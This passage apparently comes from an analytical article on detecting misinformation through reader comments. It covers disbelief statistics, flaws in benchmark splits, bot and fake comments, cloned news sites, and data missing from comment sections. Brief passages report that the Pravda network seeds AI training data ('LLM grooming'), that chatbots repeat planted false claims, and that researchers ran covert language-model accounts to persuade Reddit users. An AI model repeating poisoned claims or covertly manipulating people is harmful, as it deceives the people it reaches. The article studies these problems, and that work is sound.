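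False posts can also be popular. The median conspiracy post in the data from Tacchini and colleagues had 22 likes, compared with 14 for the median science post. *Multimodal Misinformation Detection Using Early Fusion of Linguistic, Visual, and Social Features* (2025) found that false tweets received more likes and retweets than other tweets, regardless of how popular the poster was. Many likes could therefore give a false post a low ratio and make it look safe. In the same study, adding social features to text and images raised one model's score from 0.52 to 0.59, left another at 0.56 and lowered a third from 0.54 to 0.47.

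Ranking algorithms can inflate both hostile replies and angry reactions. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes research that found X's feed put engagement above everything else.

A dislike button would reduce this guesswork, but Warwick Business School's *How social media platforms fuel extreme opinions and hate speech* points out that X and Facebook let people approve of a post with one click and offer no equivalent for disapproval. YouTube has a dislike button but stopped showing the public the number of dislikes in November 2021. The company can still use the totals, and creators can see them for their own videos, but viewers and outside researchers have lost a quick sign that an audience rejected a video. Dislikes were never a measure of accuracy, though, because people also dislike dull videos and political opponents,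 and organised groups can inflate the count.

Even likes and shares are missing from some of the data used to train detectors. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) used three collections of health posts, two of which had no engagement data. For those two, the model learned from an estimate of how likely each post was to spread, and the paper warns against treating that estimate as equivalent to real engagement.

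## How well reactions separate false content from true

All of these methods depend on readers reacting differently to false and true content. Jiang and colleagues measured that difference for one reaction, disbelief, and found it was small.

The study used 18 claims made on Twitter that PolitiFact had judged in the first half of 2019. Each claim had more than 50 replies or quote tweets in a 1% sample of Twitter, for a total of 6,809. Students gave each of these tweets two yes-or-no labels, one for belief and one for disbelief. One reply to a false claim about wildfires expresses disbelief without any of the usual words of doubt: "What kind of forest management can prevent fires. Seriously?" Overall, 35.2% of the tweets expressed disbelief and 18.8% expressed belief. The students agreed on more than 80% of the tweets in 24 of the 36 combinations of claim and label.

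Classifiers that only counted words from prepared lists had F1 scores below 0.6 for disbelief. RoBERTa, which uses the whole tweet, reached 0.82 for disbelief and 0.67 for belief. Averaging these with the scores for tweets that lack each label gives 0.86 for disbelief and 0.80 for belief. The researchers chose a cut-off that made false positives and false negatives equally common, so that the errors would cancel out in their estimate of the share of disbelieving comments.

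They then ran RoBERTa over 2.6 million Facebook, Twitter and YouTube comments on 5,303 claims that Snopes or PolitiFact had checked. When comparing true and false claims, they left out comments written after the fact-check appeared.

| Claims | Comments expressing disbelief | Comments expressing belief |
|---|---|---|
| True | 12% | 26% |
| Mixed | 14% | 21% |
| False | 15% | 20% |

A comment expressing belief is slightly more informative than one expressing disbelief. Disbelief multiplies the odds that the content is false by only 1.25, while belief divides them by 1.3 (26 / 20).

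Classifier errors probably make the gap in disbelief look narrower than it is. The errors cancel out only if about 35% of comments express disbelief, as in the labelled tweets. At the scores above, RoBERTa wrongly marks about 10% of comments that express no disbelief, and comments of that kind were much more common in the larger collection. At the same error rates, the real shares there would be roughly 3% under true claims and 7% under false ones. This estimate is very rough because a small change in the error rate would change it a lot. A person might therefore learn more from each comment than the figure of 1.25 implies, but a detector has only the classifier's labels.

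Disbelief under false claims barely rose over time, by 0.001 percentage points a day, or less than half a point a year, so readers did not gradually recognize the claims as false. After a fact-check appeared, disbelief rose by 5 points and belief fell by 3.4. Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether the fact-checks had changed readers' minds or attracted different readers. The rise in disbelief is larger than the gap between true and false claims, so a detector that uses comments written after a fact-check may mostly be detecting the fact-checkers' verdict.

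Facebook commenters expressed less disbelief than those on YouTube, and more belief than those on YouTube or Twitter. The claims and audiences also differed, so the platforms themselves may not explain the differences. Still, a threshold that works on one platform could be wrong for another.

### From comments to a probability

Suppose that 5% of claims are false, and that 15 of the 100 comments under a new claim express disbelief. If the comments were independent of each other, the likelihood ratio would be:

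(0.15 / 0.12)^15 × (0.85 / 0.88)^85 ≈ 1.5

The 15 disbelieving comments raise the odds of falsehood by a factor of 28, but the other 85 lower them by a factor of 19. Together they move the odds from 1:19 to about 1.5:19, which raises the probability of falsehood from 5% to about 7%.

With 150 disbelieving comments out of 1,000, the share is still 15%, but the likelihood ratio is about 54 and the probability that the content is false is 74%. With 120 out of 1,000, that probability would fall to about 0.1%. Thirty fewer disbelieving comments would change the result from probably false to almost certainly true, which is far more confidence than the evidence justifies.

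The mistake is to treat the comments as independent. Besides copying each other, commenters belong to the same audience and respond to the same wording, so even readers who never saw each other's comments would tend to react alike. Statisticians correct for this by working out how many independent comments would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of comments, and ρ is the share of the variation in disbelief that comes from differences between claims. Across the 18 claims, the share of disbelieving tweets had a variance of 0.03, so ρ is about 0.03 / (0.35 × 0.65), or 0.13. By this estimate, 100 comments carry as much information as about seven independent ones, and 1,000 comments as much as about eight. Collecting more comments under the same claim therefore soon stops helping, and eight independent comments are far too few to raise the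 probability much above 5%.

Disbelief also varies much more from claim to claim than it does between true and false claims on average. It ranged from 0% to 62.4% across the 18 claims, with a standard deviation of about 17 points, whereas the average gap between true and false claims was three points. If true and false claims both varied that much, a randomly chosen false claim would attract more disbelief than a randomly chosen true one only about 55% of the time, or about 60% if they varied half as much. The 18 claims included a lot of misinformation, so the spread across all claims may well be different.

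Disbelief varies by subject too. In *This is Fake News* (2022), Miyazaki, Uchiba and colleagues classified 44.8% of 1.25 million direct replies to false Covid tweets as debunking. That is about three times the share of disbelieving comments that Jiang and colleagues found under false claims. Part of the difference arises because Miyazaki and colleagues counted insults to the tweet's author as debunking. Their study had no true tweets for comparison, so the higher figure doesn't show that readers were better at recognising false claims about Covid.

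### Sources that attract fewer questions

Some disinformation sources draw fewer questions from readers than trusted sources do. In *Identifying and Understanding User Reactions to Deceptive and Trusted Social News Sources*, Glenski, Weninger and Volkova (2018) collected 10.8 million tweets and 6.2 million Reddit comments that reacted to news sources between January 2016 and January 2017, and used a neural network to sort them into types such as questions, appreciation and elaboration. Twitter users questioned disinformation sources less often and more slowly than trusted ones, so a detector that counted questions would have ranked the trusted sources as more suspicious. Users also expressed appreciation for disinformation sources more often and faster than for trusted ones.

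The labels apply to sources that an EU task force had identified as spreading disinformation, not to individual stories. These sources accounted for 82% of the tweets about deceptive sources. Without them, the pattern reversed, and users questioned the remaining deceptive sources (clickbait, conspiracy and propaganda) more often than trusted ones. On Reddit, deceptive sources attracted slightly more questions than trusted ones, with or without the disinformation sources. The Twitter data also included retweets without added comments, so some of the "questions" may be headlines that end in a question mark.

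One likely reason for the Twitter result is that people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows a disinformation source probably likes what it publishes, and the people most likely to object never see its posts. Reddit users subscribe to topics instead, so they are more likely to see sources they would not have chosen. This may be why they reacted so similarly to trusted and deceptive sources.

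Comments can depend more on who reads a post than on what it claims. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes two Weibo users who posted the same false rumour about the death of a famous Chinese actor, in identical words. Comments under one post denied the rumour, while comments under the other supported it. A detector that relied on stance alone could not have classified both posts correctly.

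Partisanship also makes disbelief a less reliable sign of falsehood. Jiang and colleagues suggest that readers may doubt whatever the other side says, which would help explain why 12% of comments under true claims expressed disbelief. Miyazaki and colleagues found that the most frequent debunkers were highly partisan and well connected within their own groups. A politician who says something accurate to an audience with many opponents may therefore face more disbelief than a hoaxer with a friendly audience. Most of the claims Jiang and colleagues studied were political, and people may react differently to less divisive subjects, such as health or science.

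Readers who know nothing about a subject can judge a claim only by how plausible it sounds. Many read little more than the headline. Glenski and colleagues cite studies that found that nobody had opened 59% of the shortened links shared on Twitter, and that people had voted on 73% of Reddit posts without reading the linked article. Readers may doubt a surprising but accurate report more than a false story that matches their expectations. Someone who fabricates a story to deceive has an incentive to make it plausible, so disinformation may attract less doubt than careless errors do.

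### Ranking claims for human checkers

These problems matter less if a person makes the final decision. Even an unreliable ranking is then useful, as long as it puts more false claims near the top than chance would. With a base rate of 5%, a checker who picks 100 claims at random will find about five false ones. A checker who picks claims with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 will find about seven. That is 40% more for the same work, but about 93 of the 100 claims are still true.

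The ranking may do better than this on a live feed. Jiang and colleagues studied only claims that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, so even the true ones had probably seemed doubtful to somebody. Most posts in an ordinary feed are things nobody disputes, such as birthday greetings and match results. Reactions should be quite good at separating these from disputed claims, even if they are poor at the checker's task of telling true disputed claims from false ones.

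A detector could also compare the reactions to a post with those to earlier posts from the same account. If 20% of the comments under a politician's posts usually express disbelief, a post with 22% is unremarkable, but 22% would stand out on a page where the usual share is 2%. This comparison would remove some of the variation caused by hostile or friendly audiences. It would not help with a new account, or with a page whose followers believe everything it posts.

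Miyazaki and colleagues suggest using spontaneous debunking to decide which items to check first, but their data also show how many false tweets such a queue would miss. They had 10,190 tweets that fact-checkers or experts had judged false. Only 22% had received a reply, and only 15% had received a reply that debunked them. Among 333,470 tweets that linked to suspicious websites, 9% had a reply and 3% had a debunking one. Debunking was also slower than other kinds of response. (Nearly half of the tweets on the original lists had disappeared before the researchers collected the replies, and these may have attracted more objections than the ones that remained.)

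Platforms already use a similar arrangement. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023), a survey of 248 papers on misinformation detection, notes that user reports still prompt much of the platforms' work on harmful content and that human moderators do that work.

### Why benchmark scores are higher

Published detectors seem to do much better than a three-point gap would allow. About 70% of the papers in Xiao and Mayer's survey that reported scores gave an accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Much of the difference comes from what the datasets contain and how researchers split them into training and test sets.

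Weibo 16, a popular dataset, consists of 2,313 false rumours that Weibo's official fact-checking platform had debunked and 2,351 posts from mainstream news accounts. When Mu and colleagues gave a detector only the comments, it was 92.9% accurate. Comments under the rumours contained more words such as "false", "really?" and "truth", while comments under the news posts contained more words about everyday life. The detector was therefore separating debunked rumours from ordinary news, which is much easier than separating false claims from true ones that people also dispute. Some people may also have read the official verdict before commenting.

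About half of the posts in Weibo 16 are false, which also makes the detector look more reliable than it would be if false posts were rarer. If 5% of posts were false, a detector that classified about 93% of both true and false posts correctly would raise more false alarms than correct warnings.

Researchers often build a collection by choosing a news event, searching for posts that mention it and giving them all the same label. Wu and Hooi (2022) show a problem with this method in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*. Twitter15, a collection of 1,490 tweets, includes 80 about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled "true", and 78 of them contain his name. If a researcher splits the tweets at random into training and test sets, some of the 80 end up in each. A detector can then get the ones in the test set right by learning that "Paul Walker"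 means "true".

Wu and Hooi retested eight published detectors, keeping all the tweets about each event in the same set. On the Twitter16 collection, the best accuracy fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. Random guessing among the four labels (true, false, unverified and not a rumour) would be right about 25% of the time.

They also tested how much comments help with events that a detector has never seen. On Twitter15, a simple classifier was 33.8% accurate with only the text of the original tweet and 48.7% accurate when it averaged in the comments. On PHEME, adding the comments lowered its accuracy from 42.8% to 32.6%. Comments can evidently help with a new event, but they can also obscure the information in the post.

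Another shortcut comes from combining tweets from several earlier collections. All the tweets that Twitter16 took from one earlier study were true, and they also tended to attract fewer reactions over a shorter period. Wu and Hooi gave a classifier only the number of reactions to each tweet and the length of time those reactions spanned. It was 55.6% accurate, better than any of the eight published detectors on unseen events, probably because it had learned to distinguish the tweets by source. The same approach did not work on PHEME, which has a single source.

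Dividing posts into training and test sets by date is another realistic way to evaluate a classifier. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, compared this with random division for classifiers that read only the posts. On Twitter15, BERT's F1 score was 0.879 with random division and 0.529 with division by date. With random division, 23% of the test tweets were nearly identical to a training tweet, and BERT classified all of them correctly. With division by date, only 2% of the test tweets were.

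Comments could in principle reduce this problem, because "this is fake" means the same thing under any story. The table below gives accuracies from Mu, Song and colleagues' study of detectors that use comments. For the last column, they reversed the date order, training on newer posts and testing on older ones.

| Collection | What the detector reads | Random division | Older to newer | Newer to older |
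|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | Post and comments | 0.838 | 0.415 | 0.498 |
| Twitter16 | Post and comments | 0.854 | 0.489 | 0.517 |
| Weibo 16 | Post and comments | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.792 |
| Weibo 16 | Comments only | 0.929 | 0.938 | 0.730 |
| Weibo 20 | Post and comments | 0.959 | 0.850 | 0.940 |
| Weibo 20 | Comments only | 0.925 | 0.851 | 0.944 |

On the Twitter collections, the detectors' accuracy collapsed even when they had the comments. The Weibo detectors did much better. In Weibo 16, one that used only comments lost no accuracy when trained on older posts and tested on newer ones. But its accuracy fell by 20 points when the periods were reversed, so even the comments differed between periods. The Weibo posts also had many more comments (an average of 804 in Weibo 16, against 22 in Twitter15), and distinguishing rumours from mainstream news is an easy test.

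Some test items have no clear answer. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), eight experts examined 1,230 claims from 29 collections. Each judged at least half of the claims they saw impossible to assess without searching for more evidence. For example, nobody can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator it means. A detector that labels such claims correctly from their text alone probably relies on an incidental pattern in the data. In TruthSeeker2023, for instance, nearly every tweet that mentioned a politician other than Donald Trump had the label "false". Comments may supply some of the missing context, since a reader may know who the senator is.

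Few researchers have tested their detectors under realistic conditions. In Xiao and Mayer's survey, 42% of the papers on whole articles trained and tested on the same topics. Only one of the papers on single claims reported results from a real-time test, though many papers gave the slowness of human fact-checking as a reason for automating it.

### Comments that are not organic

All these figures become less reliable if some commenters are not ordinary readers. In *How Humans versus Bots React to Deceptive and Trusted News Sources*, Glenski, Weninger and Volkova (2018) used Botometer, a tool that scores how automated an account appears, to estimate the share of bots among Twitter accounts that often reacted to news sources in 2016.

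| Type of source | Reactions from bots | Reactions from accounts without a score |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| Clickbait | 15.1% | 12.4% |
| Conspiracy | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| Propaganda | 11.5% | 17.9% |
| Disinformation | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Bots were almost as active around trusted sources as around disinformation, so their presence did not distinguish the two. They were more prominent in some types of reaction, and posted 25% of what the researchers' model classified as answers to propaganda sources. These figures are ten years old and depend on Botometer's accuracy, but they are large compared with the gap a detector relies on. If 15 of 100 comments under a false claim express disbelief, adding just 25 supportive comments would lower the share to 12%, the average for true claims.

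Jiang and colleagues doubted that bots had much effect on their results, because other researchers had found that bots mostly repeat information and rarely comment. They also compared the accounts in their labelled data with Twitter's list of accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that paid people to post under false identities, and found no overlap. But such a list includes only accounts that someone has already exposed. Xiao and Mayer point out that these lists took a lot of manual investigation to compile, and that some depended on information that was not public. A classifier trained on them recognises accounts that behave like the known ones, so it may miss accounts that use new tactics.

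Language models have made repetition a less reliable clue, because one operator can now run many accounts that each write something different and relevant. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run such accounts there for months to test how persuasive the models were. Someone promoting a false story could use similar accounts to comment on it.

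Misleading comments lowered the F1 score of every detector that Tong, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CogniDir*, tested, including a drop from 0.902 to 0.727 for dEFEND on Weibo 16. Their defence is to train a detector on several kinds of misleading comment and concentrate on the kinds that it handles worst. It works in a loop:

1. The detector trains on posts accompanied by equal numbers of each kind of misleading comment.
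2. The researchers test it on each kind separately. They record a, the share of posts it classifies correctly, and q, the typical probability that it gives to the correct answer.
3. They calculate a vulnerability score for each kind: s = −a × ln(q) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − q). The score is high when the detector is often wrong or unsure.
4. In the next round, each kind's share of the training comments is proportional to s + 1.

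Suppose three kinds of comment score 0.36, 0.62 and 0.68. Adding 1 to each score and dividing by the total gives them shares of 29%, 35% and 36% in the next round. The added 1 keeps the shares fairly close together, so the detector continues to train on the kinds it already handles well.

On Weibo 16, misleading comments lowered the F1 score of Tong and colleagues' own detector from 0.955 to 0.792, and robust training brought it back to 0.945. The detector's accuracy on the kind of comment that had misled it most rose from 0.59 to 0.82. dEFEND gained much less from the training, reaching only 0.745. The test sets were small: 182 posts for Weibo 16 and 55 for RumourEval 2019. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully test the defence against comments from unfamiliar language models or misleading comments that occur naturally online.

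Detective weights flags by each user's record. Doing the same with comments avoids the need to recognise misleading text, but most genuine readers have no more of a record than a new fake account. Having a person check the queue also helps, but mainly against false accusations. The checker loses some time clearing a true story that fake accounts call false, but may never see a false story that they praise.

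## Sites and channels where there are no comments to read

Fake comments can drown out readers' doubts, but on many sites and channels a detector finds no comments of any kind. There are five possible reasons:

| Why there are no comments | Example | Will they appear later? |
|---|---|---|
| Readers have no way to reply in public | An AI chatbot's answer | No |
| The publisher or author has turned comments off | A newspaper that has closed its comment section | Only if somebody turns them back on |
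| Readers discuss the story in private | A story that people forward to a family group | Not in public |
| Nobody has commented yet | A post from five minutes ago | Perhaps |
| Comments exist, but the detector cannot collect them | Posts on a platform that has closed its data feed | Only if the platform grants access |

### Cloned newspapers and copied articles

*Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues, 2022) found that a pro-Russian operation had set up more than 50 domain names that imitated 17 news outlets, including Bild and the Guardian. ClearSky's *Doppelgänger NG* (2024) counted more than 150 domains. The US government seized 32 in September 2024, but CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites* found that only half of them seemed to imitate real news outlets.

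DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024) quotes a US affidavit that called one copy a "nearly identical duplication" of the Washington Post's site, with links to real Post articles. Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*, a technical report on the 2022 sites, explains that their front pages redirected to the authentic ones, so readers could reach a false article only through its exact link. Some articles opened only for visitors in Germany, and visitors elsewhere saw a Brothers Grimm fairy tale instead.

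Qurium doesn't record whether the false articles had comment boxes. Readers probably couldn't comment on them, because the operators would have had to run their own comment software, and a box copied from the real newspaper probably wouldn't have worked.

Readers did object on Facebook, where the operation advertised its articles. Alaphilippe and colleagues report that the operation's pages soon received bad reviews and mocking comments, including one awarding the author a bonus of 800 rubles. Most of the other engagement was fake likes. The operators usually abandoned a page after one campaign, so the objections were scattered over dozens of pages. A detector that covered only the cloned sites would have missed them.

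The Pravda network copies articles instead of designs. Its software takes material from Russian state media and Telegram channels, translates it and republishes it on sites aimed at particular countries. Counts of the network vary because some researchers count sites and others count web addresses:

- VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), by the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, listed at least 193 sites, most of them older ones aimed at Russia and Ukraine.
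- The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 distinct sites at 182 addresses.
- DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) gives the latest figures, more than 150 websites and more than 80 languages.

VIGINUM doesn't mention comment boxes either. The American Sunlight Project found that the sites had no search function and that scrolling sometimes failed, so their owners evidently put little effort into serving readers. The Government of Slovenia's *The network of fake Pravda sites* (2025) adds that the Slovenian site lists no editor, publisher or address, so a reader who noticed an error would not know whom to write to.

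Most comment boxes would probably have stayed empty anyway. In 2023, the five sites aimed at Western countries published 152,464 articles in less than three months. They had about 154,000 visits in November of that year, or roughly three per article at that rate of publishing. If one visit in 100 led to a comment, there would be one comment for every 33 articles. The site for the United States had even fewer visits per article. It published 3,474 articles in two days in January 2025, after receiving only 955 visits in all of December.

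Automatically written news sites are more numerous. NewsGuard (2026) announced in March that it and Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, had identified more than 3,000 "AI content farms". These sites publish large amounts of generated and often inaccurate news to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. According to The Decoder, the number had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. At that rate, there would be between 5,700 and 7,500 by December 2026. The count is based on how a site produces its text, so it doesn't show whether readers can comment. Many may well have comment boxes, since common blogging software includes one.

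### Answers that only one person sees

Most chatbot conversations are private, so other readers cannot comment on the answers. Grok's public replies on X are an exception, because other users can read and dispute them. Users who doubt an answer can tell the chatbot, but only the company that runs it could count those doubts.

Sites with hardly any human readers may still reach people through chatbots. The American Sunlight Project thinks the Pravda network is most likely aimed at the software that collects web pages for search engines and AI training, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use for training. The archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

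It is less clear how much of this material models learn. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about alleged American biolabs in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. But the model could not reproduce anything from a Doppelganger site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The model also predates most Pravda articles, so the test could not show whether newer models have memorised them.

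Chatbots can also pick up false claims by searching the web. An audit in NewsGuard's *Reports* found that leading chatbots spread pro-China false claims 33% of the time when prompted in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. The share in everyday use is probably much lower, because these audits test claims already known to be false. But one false article can lead to thousands of answers, each worded differently and read by one person. Even if many of those people were sceptical, other readers would not see their doubts and be warned.

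### Why newspapers closed their comments

Many reputable publishers have closed their comment sections. Popular Science closed its comments in September 2013, citing research in which rude comments changed how readers saw the science in an article. Reuters stopped taking comments on news stories in November 2014 because much of the discussion had moved to social media. NPR, the American public broadcaster, followed in August 2016. The 491,000 comments it had received in one month came from only 19,400 people, about 0.06% of its website's users.

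The Kyiv Post, an English-language newspaper in Ukraine, removed comments from its site, blaming trolls, personal attacks and comments that advocated violence. It said other news organisations had done the same for the same reasons. It sent readers to its moderated Facebook group and left open the possibility of restoring comments on its own site.

None of these reasons involves avoiding correction. A detector may lose little when a comment section closes. At NPR, fewer than one user in 1,000 had been commenting, though those few could have included someone who knew that a story was wrong.

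Authors can also limit who may reply to an individual post. Most of the vaccine tweets that Ma and colleagues collected either had no replies or did not allow everyone to respond. A detector needs to distinguish these two cases, because an author who blocks replies has prevented objections, while a tweet that is open to all may have had no readers.

### Private chats and one-way channels

On 3 February 2026, nine Telegram channels and twenty Pravda sites claimed that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had described the situation at the front as catastrophic in a phone call with Belgium's prime minister. The posts cited a short article from Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. DFRLab found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet that reported the call, and concluded that it probably never happened.

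The story appeared in 11 languages, so a detector could easily mistake the copies for independent reports that nobody disputed. A Telegram channel broadcasts to its subscribers, and its owner decides whether they can comment. When someone forwards a post to friends, the discussion also moves to a chat that outsiders cannot read.

The network's own channels have tiny audiences. The American Sunlight Project found 67 of them, with a median of eight subscribers and a maximum of 864. VIGINUM had earlier found that the network's posts on Telegram and VK, a Russian social network, drew little or no response. The larger problem is therefore the popular channels that carry the same stories and the private groups their subscribers forward them to.

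WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. If someone replies "this is an old hoax", neither researchers nor the company can count that reply. The exception is when a user reports a message, which sends WhatsApp a copy. These reports may be the only reactions a detector can use on WhatsApp, and only the company can use them.

### Stories that are too new

Every story starts without comments. Nan, Sheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Let Silence Speak* that few people see an item early on, and that those who comment later are unrepresentative. For example, people with professional knowledge could help expose a misleading science story, but they may rarely see suspicious posts or comment on them.

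Even finished collections can have few comments per item. In the two collections with comments that Nan and colleagues used, the average was 24 per item for Weibo21 and eight for GossipCop, which covers celebrity news. A detector meant to warn people early would have only a fraction of those comments to work with.

Researchers can measure how well a detector works without reactions by removing them from the test data. *Transferring Structure Knowledge* (2024) proposes training a model on news items paired with the complete tree of posts that spread each one, then testing it on new items without their trees. The training trees may still help if the model learned from them which kinds of text tend to spread like fake news.

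The same test would suit a site that never allows comments, but waiting there brings no new evidence and gives the story more time to spread. On a site that allows them, a checker can look at a new post again in an hour and may find the first objections.

### Comments that researchers can no longer collect

Sometimes readers object in public, but the detector's owner cannot get the data. In *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) tested a detector on 1.3 million websites in five days, taking some of the links from Twitter's and Reddit's public data feeds. In 2022, Alaphilippe and colleagues investigated Doppelganger using CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that tracked public posts.

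Those sources have since closed or become much more restricted. Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its data feed. Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive many researchers had used to collect comments, in May 2023 and began charging heavy users of its data that July. Meta shut down CrowdTangle in August 2024, though researchers can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library. Repeating Achimescu and Chachev's study of Reddit would now be harder.

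The EU's Digital Services Act has restored some access. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to public data, in real time where technically possible. Since 29 October 2025, officially vetted researchers have also been able to request non-public data. In both cases, the research must concern risks to the EU, such as disinformation.

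Researchers don't always get the data they have a right to. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law also covers research projects, so it doesn't give every newsroom a live feed of comments for its own detector. Where readers had no way to comment, there are no comments to request.

Comments can also be missing for technical reasons. DFRLab found that the web archive Common Crawl had saved only empty pages from several sites linked to Glassbridge, a pro-China operation. Those sites load their articles with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser, and the archive's software doesn't run it. Many comment sections load the same way, so the archive may contain a complete article but none of the comments that visitors could read below it.

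### Missing is not zero

In all five situations, a detector has to put something in the field for readers' doubts, and zero is the worst choice.

The error is easy to make because the share of denials among zero replies is 0 / 0, which is undefined, and many programs can't continue without a value. If a programmer substitutes zero, the detector treats the lack of replies as a lack of objections.

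Two invented stories show the effect. A local news site with open comments correctly reports that a bridge will close for repairs. A site without comments falsely reports that the bridge is about to collapse. The detector has learned from open sites that 60% of false stories and 30% of true ones attract at least three doubting comments. The base rate of false stories is 10%, and checkers read every story that the detector gives at least an 8% probability of being false.

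| | Repairs (true, open site) | Collapse (false, closed site) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubting comments | 4 out of 40 | None possible |
| **If missing counts as zero** | | |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 | 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 |
| Probability of being false | 18% | 6% |
| Goes to a checker? | Yes | No |
| **If missing stays missing** | | |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of being false | 18% | 10% |
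| Goes to a checker? | Yes | Yes |

The detector wrongly clears the false story because it treats a site without comments as one whose readers had no objections. If the comments are instead recorded as missing, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 10% until other evidence changes it.

Improving the detector would make the mistake worse. If 90% of false stories and 10% of true ones attracted three doubting comments, the signal would be excellent on open sites, but the false story on the closed site would have a ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, and about a 1% probability of being false.

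Nan and colleagues avoid the problem by using a different formula when there are no real comments:

with comments: probability = Sigmoid(MLP(r ⊕ e ⊕ c))

without comments: probability = Sigmoid(MLP(r ⊕ e))

Here e, c and r are lists of numbers that represent the news item, its real comments, and comments generated by a language model, respectively. The symbol ⊕ joins the lists, MLP is a small neural network, and Sigmoid turns its output into a number between 0 and 1. The second formula omits c instead of filling it with zeros, which the network could process as if they represented a calm discussion. In the experiments, the choice of formula depends on whether a whole collection has comments, but a working system would have to choose for each item.

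A true zero also means little if hardly anyone saw the story, because one reader's silence is as weak a sign as one user not flagging an item in Detective. Suppose 1 in 1,000 readers of a false story posts a doubt, compared with 1 in 2,000 readers of a true one. After three silent readers, roughly the number of visits per article on the Pravda sites, the likelihood ratio for false versus true is 0.998, so the silence is no more informative than a missing value. After 1,000 silent readers the ratio is 0.61, which is mildly reassuring, but this calculation assumes that readers react independently.

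Besides the number of doubts, a detector should therefore record whether readers could comment, whether its software could collect the comments and, if possible, how many people saw the item.

### Is a missing comment section suspicious?

If disinformation sites rarely allow comments, a detector could treat the lack of a comment section as a warning. Its value depends on how many reputable sites lack one too:

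likelihood ratio = share of disinformation sites without comments / share of reputable sites without comments

We can't get the first share from the counts of Doppelganger, Pravda and AI-written sites, or the second from a list of famous closures. We can still calculate the best case, in which no disinformation site has comments. The table again uses a base rate of 10%.

| Reputable sites without comments | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Probability of disinformation |
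|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 53% |
| 25% | 4 | 31% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 12% |

The lack of a comment section might have been a useful signal when nearly every newspaper had one, but it has weakened with each newspaper that closed its comments. The real ratios would also be lower than these, since some disinformation sites probably do have comment sections. The signal would be even less useful to a detector that screens all new websites, because most of them have nothing to do with news and no reason to host a discussion.

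Hounsel and colleagues used 33 features of a site's registration, security certificate and hosting to separate disinformation sites from real news, and none of them directly records whether readers can comment. One of the most useful features was which add-ons a site had installed for WordPress, a popular publishing program. Some add-ons manage comments, so this feature may carry a little information about whether readers can comment. A fairly simple direct test would be to look for comment boxes in archived copies of the 551 disinformation sites and 553 news sites in their collection.

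Treating closed comments as suspicious would also penalise some legitimate publishers. The Kyiv Post closed its comment section because of trolls, and newspapers that report on wars and propaganda are probably more likely than others to attract them. A disinformation site could avoid suspicion by adding a comment section and filling it with fake praise.

Narrower comparisons are more promising. If a newspaper allows comments but an identical-looking site does not, that is one more reason to check the web address. A page owner who normally allows replies but blocks them under one surprising claim also deserves a second look. The reason may still be innocent, since newspapers often close comments on reports about criminal trials or recent deaths.

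## Discussions that are moderated or curated

In a moderated discussion, a site, page owner, author or algorithm selects which comments appear, and those that remain look like a complete record. Readers can see that a comment section is closed, but they usually can't see that half the comments have been removed from an open one.

### Who filters a discussion, and when

| Stage | Who decides | Example | What outsiders can see |
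|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone replies | The post's author | Reply limits on X | A notice that the author has limited replies |
| Before a comment appears | The channel's owner, often through a filter | "Hold all" on YouTube | Nothing |
| Afterwards, by hiding | The post's author or the page's owner | X and Facebook | On X, the hidden replies; on Facebook, usually nothing |
| Afterwards, by deleting | The page's owner or volunteer moderators | Facebook and Reddit | At most a placeholder |
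| When a reader opens the thread | A ranking algorithm | Facebook and X | Most of the comments, after some extra clicks |

Twitter introduced reply limits in 2020. *New conversation settings coming to a Tweet near you* explained that the limits made some people feel safer and could lead to more meaningful conversations. Authors on X (formerly Twitter) can now restrict replies to accounts they follow, accounts they mention or verified accounts, and can change the setting midway through a conversation. An author could therefore leave replies open while they are friendly and restrict them when the first correction arrives. The limits don't apply to quote posts, in which people repost something with their own comment, so a detector should collect those too.

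On YouTube, the owner of a channel can hold every comment for approval. According to YouTube's *Learn about comment settings*, the owner can also hold just the comments that contain a link or a word from a list, hide everything a particular person writes, and exempt approved users from these filters. Held comments stay in a queue for up to 60 days, and nobody else sees them unless the owner approves them.

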